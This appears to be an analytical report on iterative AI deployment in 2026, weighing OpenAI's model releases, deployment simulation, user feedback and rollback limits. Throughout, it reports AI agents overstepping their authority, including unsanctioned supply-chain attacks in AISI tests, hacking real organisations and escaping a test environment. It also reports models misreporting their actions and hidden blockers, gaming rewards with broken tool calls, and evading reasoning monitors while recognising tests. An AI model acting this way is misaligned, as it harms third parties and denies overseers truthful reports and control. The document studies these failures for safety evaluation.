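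The online result makes a threefold rise in disallowed mental-health responses across ordinary use unlikely. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had put the expected rate of such responses from that model at about 0.02%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, about 39,000 replies from each version would be enough to detect a tripling of that rate, and an online test in ChatGPT could easily collect that many.

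A rise confined to the most vulnerable people would be far harder to detect. Suppose one reply in 10,000 comes from a conversation like the simulated ones, and the share of bad replies in those conversations rises from 3.3% to 9.9%. The overall rate would rise by less than seven replies in a million. To detect that increase over a base rate of 0.02%, OpenAI would need more than 70 million replies from each version and very accurate automatic labels. So both results could be right, with the average user no worse off and a small group considerably worse off.

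Keeping the June version would also have had drawbacks. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones. It also scored 54.0 against 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians. Its score in the self-harm conversations was still better than that of any default model before June, so a developer that compared it only with the March model would have seen an improvement and missed the decline from the model then in use.

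GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model for free and Go users, scored 0.911 in the self-harm conversations, which was also below the June version. But it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on gore and both kinds of sexual content.

### Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra?

Less than two months later, OpenAI refused to accept a decline in safety. It had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long and difficult tasks, to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reported that the company had dropped the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests.

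Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It also did worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

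OpenAI's delayed model was better at finishing hard tasks without help. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

The improvement and the decline may well have the same cause. Suppose an agent has to update a spreadsheet but lacks access. One that gives up easily will stop and report the problem. A more persistent one may look for another way in, and if it succeeds, it will score higher on a test that counts finished tasks. If training also favours reports that sound successful, the agent may learn to leave out how it got access.

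The two faults also make each other worse, because users can't reverse an unauthorised action they don't know about. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) described them as a potentially dangerous combination.

OpenAI had released a model with one of these faults before. In July it disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks, though it said the rates were still low. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next model, GPT-6.1, was worse at this than GPT-6 Astra.

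Either the size of the regression or the dishonesty that came with it could explain why OpenAI accepted it in July but not in September. Circumstances had also changed. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors affected the decision.

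The case gives some support to both sides. GPT-6.1 was numbered as a minor version and planned for about a month after GPT-6, yet it got worse in ways that OpenAI considered unacceptable. But OpenAI found the problem in internal tests before any public release, and it could withhold the update without leaving customers on an old model, since GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old.

Reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, noted that it might still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

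### GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results

OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, were not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how closely a model's behavior matches what people want. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "blocker deception".

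That is similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. This time OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. This kind of fix is quick and easy to reverse, but it applies to only one product. A company that uses the model through the API would probably have to write its own instructions.

Comparisons between versions are harder to trust if the newer version recognises tests more often, because it may behave better in them without behaving better elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes system card results in which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Greater awareness of testing could therefore account for some of the improvement in the workplace simulations.

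Four of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 can now be set side by side.

| Model | Better than the earlier model | Worse than the earlier model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Fewer disallowed mental-health responses forecast | More actions beyond the user's intent; more disallowed sexual content forecast | Released |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Fewer factual errors; better on health | Self-harm conversations, gore, sexual content | Released |
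| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | More persistent; better at writing | Honesty about its actions; staying within scope | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Fewer improper actions in workplace simulations | Reporting obstacles | Released |

A rule against any regression would have stopped all four. OpenAI evidently accepts some regressions, and in the three cases where it went ahead, it could point to something that limited the damage: the low rate of unwanted actions in July, the online tests and the extra safeguard for sexual content in August, and the instructions in Codex in November. For GPT-6.1, by contrast, Jain said the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

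### What does a close predecessor contribute?

A developer can judge a new model against a recent predecessor. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in two of every 1,000 tasks. There is no agreed limit on how often this may happen, so the developer can't decide whether to release the model from that rate alone. If the version already in use does it once in 1,000 tasks, the developer at least knows that the new one would double the rate. Jain explained the GPT-6.1 decision by comparing the model with the one before it.

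Conversations with the previous model also provide realistic test material. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who had allowed their data to help improve its models. It had the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation and used software to label the results. This method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, predicted about the same overall rate of violations for both models, with two significant differences: disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

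OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. The two typically differed by a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 50 in 100,000 might be estimated as 42 or 60. A small update could easily change a rate by less than this error. OpenAI therefore compares one simulation with another, which cancels the errors they share.

This method works best when the two models are similar. People use a much more capable model for different things, so past conversations predict future ones less well. Even when the models are similar, the new model writes only the last reply, so the simulation can't show how it would have steered the conversation up to that point. The August decline appeared in conversations that the new model had helped to shape from the start.

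Having a good recent version also makes it easier to withhold a bad one. OpenAI gave up some weeks of improvement when it withheld GPT-6.1, whereas a company with one release a year would have risked losing a year's work. But skipping a version makes the next step larger. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a model that was nearly eleven weeks old.

Judging a model against its predecessor can be too lenient if the predecessor was unsafe, like the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI went back to in April 2025. The standard can also be demanding by accident. GPT-6.1 was compared with a model that had just improved at staying within scope, and it might have looked better next to GPT-5.6.

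Jackson thought OpenAI's decision was right but argued that no private company should make it. The four decisions partly support that objection, since OpenAI chose the tests, the version to compare with and the losses it would accept.

A developer that keeps its old versions can run new tests on them later. OpenAI's August system card for the ChatGPT defaults had no section on alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October defaults, has one, with tests of whether the models obey restrictions and whether they deceive users about obstacles. If a later version does badly on one of these tests, OpenAI can run the same test on the August, June and May models to find out which update introduced the fault.

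## Does real use teach developers what testing misses?

A developer can test its models only for faults it knows about, and it learns of many faults from the people who use its products. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends heavily on this. The developer releases a model, watches what happens, turns the failures into tests or training data, and releases a better model.

This loop makes the next version safer only if the developer can see the harm, hears about it in time, traces it to its cause and changes the model accordingly. If each step succeeds for 80% of harms, independently of the others, only 41% of harms lead to a better model (0.8⁴). Frequent releases speed up the last step, but they don't make harms more visible and can make the causes harder to trace.

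### Who finds the faults?

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Some of these reports came from Microsoft's engineers, so the share that customers found first must be lower than 38.3%. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitoring may have improved since.

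The gap makes sense given what monitors usually measure. One Microsoft monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. A confident wrong answer from a chatbot still completes the request, so it doesn't set off that alarm. AI incidents also took about 70% longer to resolve on average, partly because the same bad output could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or misuse.

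*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 faults in a personal AI assistant. Wu, who built and runs the assistant, noticed about 70% of them by reading its messages, while thousands of automatic tests showed nothing wrong. In one case, an error page got into the assistant's stored data, and the assistant wrote a digest about a crisis at Hugging Face that never happened. Even though the developer was also the user, the faults lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. This is weak evidence about AI faults in general, because it comes from one person's system and Wu counted only faults that the automatic checks had missed.

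Developers can also look for faults that nobody reports. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users who were becoming upset, and to work out whether ChatGPT was the cause. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's guidelines. In one, ChatGPT misread an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted the user's data. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. Users appeared unable to notice some of the faults.

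### Tests built from old failures

A developer can turn a real conversation that exposed a fault into a test. OpenAI does this with its Challenging Prompts, which are real conversations in which its models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked whether these tests could forecast a new model's behaviour after release. They looked at 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one GPT-5 model to the next. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of the 13, about as many as guessing would.

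Old failures are more useful for preventing repeats. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, the checks already in place had prevented none of them, but checks written afterwards would block 87% from happening again. Such checks are valuable to a developer that updates often, since any round of training can bring an old fault back.

A test set built from answers that users flagged as wrong also leaves out the mistakes that users didn't recognise. Someone who asks about a drug dose and believes the wrong answer won't flag it. A developer could therefore improve its score on flagged answers while the more believable errors remained.

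OpenAI gets better forecasts from deployment simulation, which uses a representative sample of past conversations instead of known failures. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the same 13 cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the estimated rates were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The simulation is also hard for models to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests.

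For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming each fault would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of fault. It did better where fault rates had changed, and was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The previous model's fault rates therefore predict the new model's well when little has changed, but the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

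Williams and colleagues' worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this fault, then new, before OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

Rare faults are even harder to measure. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. If a fault occurs in one conversation in ten million, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases in that time, but the developer would learn from them only if somebody recognised one and reported it. Such cases barely change an average, which may be why OpenAI's online tests in August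 2026 showed no rise in bad replies about self-harm when its offline tests did.

### When people like what harms them

The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o showed that users can approve of a model's faults. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. They used software to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

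In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or words, often because they already regretted it. For example, some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then felt that it wasn't really theirs. Ratings can warn a developer about harms that people recognise quickly, but harms people never notice can come with high ratings. OpenAI's search for worsening moods can also miss such harms, since a person may be delighted when Claude or ChatGPT confirms their delusion.

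Training on human preferences doesn't always make disempowering answers more common. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such a model scores answers much as a reward model does. The researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. This neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers, though raw ratings alone would have suggested an increase.

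Sharma and colleagues also had trouble tracing the harm to a model version. In the rated conversations, potentially disempowering exchanges became more common around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, and the people giving feedback may also have changed. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem with ChatGPT, where the rate of a fault often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. They noted that changes to the system prompt could explain some of the variation.

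### Selection as an unstated reward

Users can influence the next model even when the developer doesn't collect ratings. People post AI-written text online, mostly when they find it useful, and developers later train new models on text from the web. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue that this selection amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody has explicitly defined.

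Their proof compares two methods of training. In REINFORCE, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the developer gives each answer a reward R and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Averaged over N answers, the adjustment is

average of R × ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and ∇ log π is the change to the model's weights that would raise that probability fastest. If R is 1 for every answer people keep and 0 for every answer they discard, the discarded answers drop out of the average. The result is

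REINFORCE adjustment = (N₊ ÷ N) × ordinary training adjustment on the kept answers

where N₊ is the number of kept answers. If people keep 30 answers out of 100, both methods push the model in the same direction, and REINFORCE pushes 30% as hard. Someone who shares a good travel plan is therefore helping to set the reward. Answers from older models fit into the same formula, with weights that correct for how likely the current model is to produce them.

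The match is exact for a single adjustment using answers the model has just produced. In practice, developers make many adjustments on a fixed collection of text, mostly written by people, and then add safety training. So the proof identifies a pressure on the next model but doesn't predict how that model will behave.

Corrêa and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using 1,000 tasks in each of three planning puzzles. In Blocksworld the model rearranges stacks of blocks, in Rovers it plans the work of robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes around a grid. A program kept only the correct plans, choosing the shortest when a task had several. They trained the next generation of the model on these plans, including those from earlier generations, and repeated the process five times. The number of solved tasks rose by 196% in both Blocksworld and Sokoban, and by 401%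 in Rovers.

Most of the improvement came from training only on correct plans. In Blocksworld, the original model solved 52 tasks on average, and the fifth generation solved 154. When Corrêa and colleagues kept the wrong plans too, the fifth generation solved only 79, although it had trained on 4,017 examples instead of 356. They deliberately tested the models on the same tasks that had supplied the training examples, so the results don't show how well the skill carries over to new puzzles. But the later models did go beyond repeating easy solutions. The original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

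They warn that an unstated reward may work against safety training, and that any bias in what people select may build up from one model generation to the next. They didn't test this, but arithmetic shows how bias could build up. Suppose a model gives honest and flattering answers equally often, and people share 10% of the honest ones and 15% of the flattering ones. Flattering answers then make up 60% of what people share. If each new model copies the shared mix and people keep the same habits, the ratio of flattering to honest answers grows by half every round. After a year, 60% of the model's answers would be flattering with one annual round, compared with over 99% with monthly rounds.

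Mixing in older answers would slow this down, and a developer would probably notice the problem long before the twelfth round. Still, the example shows why a developer that trains models on real use needs a test of honesty that doesn't depend on which answers users keep.

### A new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes software for programmers, learns from real use. The company turns programmers' responses to its Composer model into rewards, retrains the model, tests it for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, programmers kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

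Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer began making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

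Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes such tricks easier to catch, because a programmer who needs working code will complain, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. This is plausible for faults that programmers notice within about an hour, which is how long Composer's feedback usually takes. But if someone discovers a security hole 30 days after accepting the code, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions by then, all trained on data that counted the faulty edit as a success.

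### Could a developer learn from fewer people?

Much of this learning doesn't require a public release. In July 2026 OpenAI described giving its own staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions of a kind existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious repeat in the following weeks.

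OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, which is fair because every step of the loop worked. But the first users were staff, and the company paused to fix the model before letting more people use it. The case supports starting small and being willing to pause, but it provides little evidence about how often to update a public chatbot.

Simulation can reduce exposure further. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Another model imitated the files and online services, so GPT-5.5 couldn't damage real ones. A third model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and did no better than chance at picking out the real one. The method still depends on records of earlier use.

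Staff also differ from the public. If 3,000 employees each send 50 messages a day, their 4.5 million messages a month would produce about 22 cases of a fault that affects one message in 200,000. But they may produce none if the fault appears only when a lonely teenager talks to the chatbot every night. Internal use is therefore a better test of coding agents, which staff use much as customers do, than of a chatbot's effect on vulnerable people.

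Internal use doesn't keep every failure inside the company either. In one of the incidents OpenAI described, the model posted its results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several outsiders had already used the method in their own work.

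## What if the release is large or the harm cannot be undone?

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo everything it has already done. This weakens one of the main arguments for small updates, that they are easy to reverse. Large releases also have problems, even when the developer is unusually careful.

### Everything changes on one day

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Users who disliked GPT-5 could not switch back. The new software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question also broke down for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake.

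A developer can easily avoid that mistake by keeping the old model available for a few months after releasing a much better one. It is harder to avoid changing many behaviours together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, lists improvements in resisting misuse, staying within the limits of a task and protecting users under 18. It also discloses that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Customers who wanted the improvements also had to accept a model that was harder to monitor. OpenAI knew that Astra's control over its written reasoning had grown during reinforcement learning, but was still looking for the cause at release.

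A single launch date also puts pressure on testers. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the week Astra was released, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model so often showed that it knew it was being tested. After the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test, which a wrong setting had distorted. Still, OpenAI's notices of its small updates mention no outside testing, so outside testers may get even less time with a monthly update.

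### How OpenAI slowed down for Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

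On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, including in training. According to Axios, this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

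By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the safeguards the company added in the meantime. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter rules to accounts that looked risky. New monitors read the model's reasoning and could stop a task, which OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The company gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

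Astra then went to selected organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. That is quick for a model with a rating OpenAI had never given before. But the major release gave the company an obvious point to stop and a long list of things to check. Monthly updates might have reached the same level of ability without any one of them seeming important enough to hold back.

### Better behaved, or worse?

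OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. It had good reason to test that claim carefully, because it had disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI based one of its new tests on the incident.

In that test, OpenAI gave the model very hard or impossible hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby that was not part of the task. Another test began just after a second model had refused permission for an action. A third put ordinary obstacles in the model's way, such as a message denying access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own simulations before the public release. Their results suggest the opposite, as the last row below shows.

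| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal of permission | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in workplace tasks, under default rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Took a seriously misaligned action in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| AISI: carried an unsanctioned attack to its last stage | 6.3% | 29.2% |

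AISI gave the models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It counted how often they attacked software projects outside the exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off OpenAI's classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt without them.

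*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates as 29% and 6%. The more exact figures in the table come from *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.5 never ran such an attack, although AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

OpenAI also ran its tests of restrictions without safeguards, so missing safeguards don't explain the disagreement. The instructions probably explain some of it. In two of OpenAI's tests, the model had just run into an explicit refusal or barrier, whereas AISI's standard instructions listed what the model could attack and didn't mention the open internet. When AISI added that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks in the ten worst scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra may therefore be much better at obeying explicit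 prohibitions but still too willing to take actions its instructions don't address.

In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never asked. Astra always got the same automatic reply, which told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission. The results might have been different if a person had replied.

How often a model completes an attack also depends on its ability. Suppose an older model tries in 40% of runs and succeeds in 15% of those, while a newer one tries in 35% and succeeds in 80%. The newer model tries less often but completes attacks in 28% of runs, compared with 6% for the older one. Greater ability can't be the whole explanation for Astra, since Souly and colleagues found that it took unsanctioned actions more often in general.

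Astra may also have realised that it was in a simulation. This could make OpenAI's results look too good if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and AISI's look too bad if it attacks only because it thinks nothing is real. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still took about 57% fewer serious misaligned actions than Sol. AISI thinks awareness may have driven some of the attacks, but still finds them concerning. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated and then acted against them.

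Even one evaluator can get quite different numbers. AISI's early result, published in the system card on launch day, was 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. On 28 September, when paying customers had been using Astra for weeks, AISI published a figure of 29.2%. The rise may be partly because AISI had made its simulation more realistic. The two figures may also not count exactly the same behaviour.

Both sets of results can be right, because the average task can get safer while the worst kind of failure becomes more common. Suppose people give an agent 100 million tasks, and one in 100,000 resembles AISI's scenarios. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would cut serious misaligned actions in ordinary work from about 135,000 to 63,000. In the 1,000 tasks resembling those scenarios, it would raise completed attacks from 63 to 292, not counting any that safeguards would stop. *GPT 6 Astra the system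 card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour is itself a warning sign.

### What a rollback can't repair

A quick rollback is worth most when the harm stops as soon as the model is gone. Suppose a faulty update affects 100 new people a day, and each of them suffers until the developer withdraws it. If that takes T days, the total is

½ × 100 × T² person-days

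which is 800 after four days and 200 after two. Halving the response time removes three-quarters of the harm. If the harm is permanent, the same improvement cuts the number of people harmed from 400 to 200, and does nothing for those 200. Rollback then protects only the people who would have used the faulty version later.

Permanent harm also limits what a staged rollout can do. In the earlier example, the developer needed 300 cases to tell a fault from noise. That may be acceptable if the fault is a badly formatted table, but not if each case is a suicide. The developer has to find faults that serious before release or limit the damage in some other way.

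Some of an agent's actions are easier to reverse than others. A deleted file may have a backup, and a bank may refund a payment, but nobody can make an outsider forget private data. OpenAI designed a set of workplace tests to tempt models into mistakes. Under the default rules, Astra took no destructive actions in these tests. Most of its failures were of kinds that a backup can't fix, including data leaks in 4.5% of the relevant tests and unauthorised transactions in 4.3%.

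In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models that had live internet access. AISI later found that in 10 of those runs, an agent acted without authorisation against real people or organisations. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the actions had already happened. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models tested by two organisations had sometimes compromised outside systems. According to OpenAI, AISI had not told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and AISI considers this a possible cause.

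Withdrawing a model also doesn't erase what people have used it to learn about software flaws. While OpenAI was testing Astra's hacking ability, the model discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack on the test software. OpenAI began reporting both to the people who maintain that software. If a criminal had used Astra to find them, the criminal could still have exploited them after the model was withdrawn, on any computer whose owner hadn't installed a fix.

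Published weights are the clearest case of a release that can't be undone, because once people have downloaded a model, the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. This turns an advantage of frequent releases into a drawback. If a developer publishes a faulty model in March and fixes it in April, the faulty version remains available permanently, whereas a developer that publishes once a year might have found the fault in April and never released it. The current risk from published weights depends on the most dangerous version anyone has kept, while the risk from a hosted model depends mostly on the current version.

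Holding back a hosted model doesn't keep its abilities out of reach for long either. In a summary of its 2026 tests, AISI put the best downloadable models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra give defenders roughly half a year to prepare.

### Crossing a line in small steps

Keeping each update small may not prevent irreversible harm, because a model can improve gradually at each part of a task and suddenly become able to do the whole thing. This could happen with an attack that has 30 steps, all of which the model must get right.

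| Success rate per step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% more than triples the chance of completing the whole attack, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps.

Tests of Astra show a similar pattern. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports a fairly small gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on short network-attack exercises, from 94% to 100%, but on long scenarios the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. AISI later tested the models on a simulated company network that its designers had tried to secure, with no deliberate way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed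 all 12. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the safeguards were off, so the public versions would do worse.

Astra was a large step, since OpenAI built it on its largest training run so far. But if the company had made the same progress in ten smaller releases, one of them would still have been the first that could break into such a network. The cost formula for step size doesn't account for this if the developer measures a step by the amount of training. The time between releases is also a poor measure of step size. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* says that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI later withheld, already existed when GPT-6 came out and that most of its training could be done in a week.

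Small steps do help a developer that tests each one for dangerous abilities. If ability grows by twelve units between tests, a model may be almost twelve units past the danger threshold before anyone finds out, whereas testing after every unit limits the overshoot to at most one. The developer can test intermediate versions without releasing them, so frequent testing is compatible with infrequent releases.

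### Trying a large step on a few people

A limited preview lets a developer release a much more capable model while keeping exposure low. OpenAI gave some outsiders GPT-5.6 Sol well before its general release in July 2026. *Vibe Check* (Parrott, 2026) describes how staff at Every, a technology publication, used it for about a month, then lost access at the end of June while it went through government review. They missed it badly, and one compared going back to GPT-5.5 to shooting a basketball twice as heavy as the one he was used to. Withdrawing a much better model is therefore unpopular even with a few users, and a developer would face far more resistance from millions.

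The preview lasted long enough to reveal some faults. Late in testing, Every's head of operations caught a serious calculation error, which shook her confidence in the model. The engineers found that it tended to build far more than a task needed. Parrott also praised it for refusing to publish code until a colleague gave permission. But OpenAI disclosed the same month that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely. A small group of enthusiastic professionals can easily miss a rare fault, and may see the opposite behaviour in their own work.

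Astra's first stage was much shorter. OpenAI planned to extend access from selected organisations to paying customers and developers within days, which is too little time to notice anything that builds up over weeks. The restriction on what the model would do for most people lasted longer. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and called the release "deliberately more conservative".

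Restricting abilities works only while the restrictions hold. If Astra refuses 91.5% of skilled attempts to trick it and each attempt is independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has further safeguards behind the model's own refusals, so the real odds should be lower. Limiting the full model to a short list of known testers doesn't depend on refusals in the same way, but it also denies access to many defenders who could use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

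A preview limits harm most reliably when the people at risk are the people using the model. An agent with internet access can also affect people who don't use it. AISI's July incident involved one exercise, 122 runs and a team of specialists, yet it reached real people and organisations that had never agreed to take part. For agents, exposure therefore has to include everyone they can reach. AISI avoided that risk in its tests of Astra by simulating the whole internet, but it then did not know how far the model had detected the simulation.

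## Can outsiders tell which version did what?

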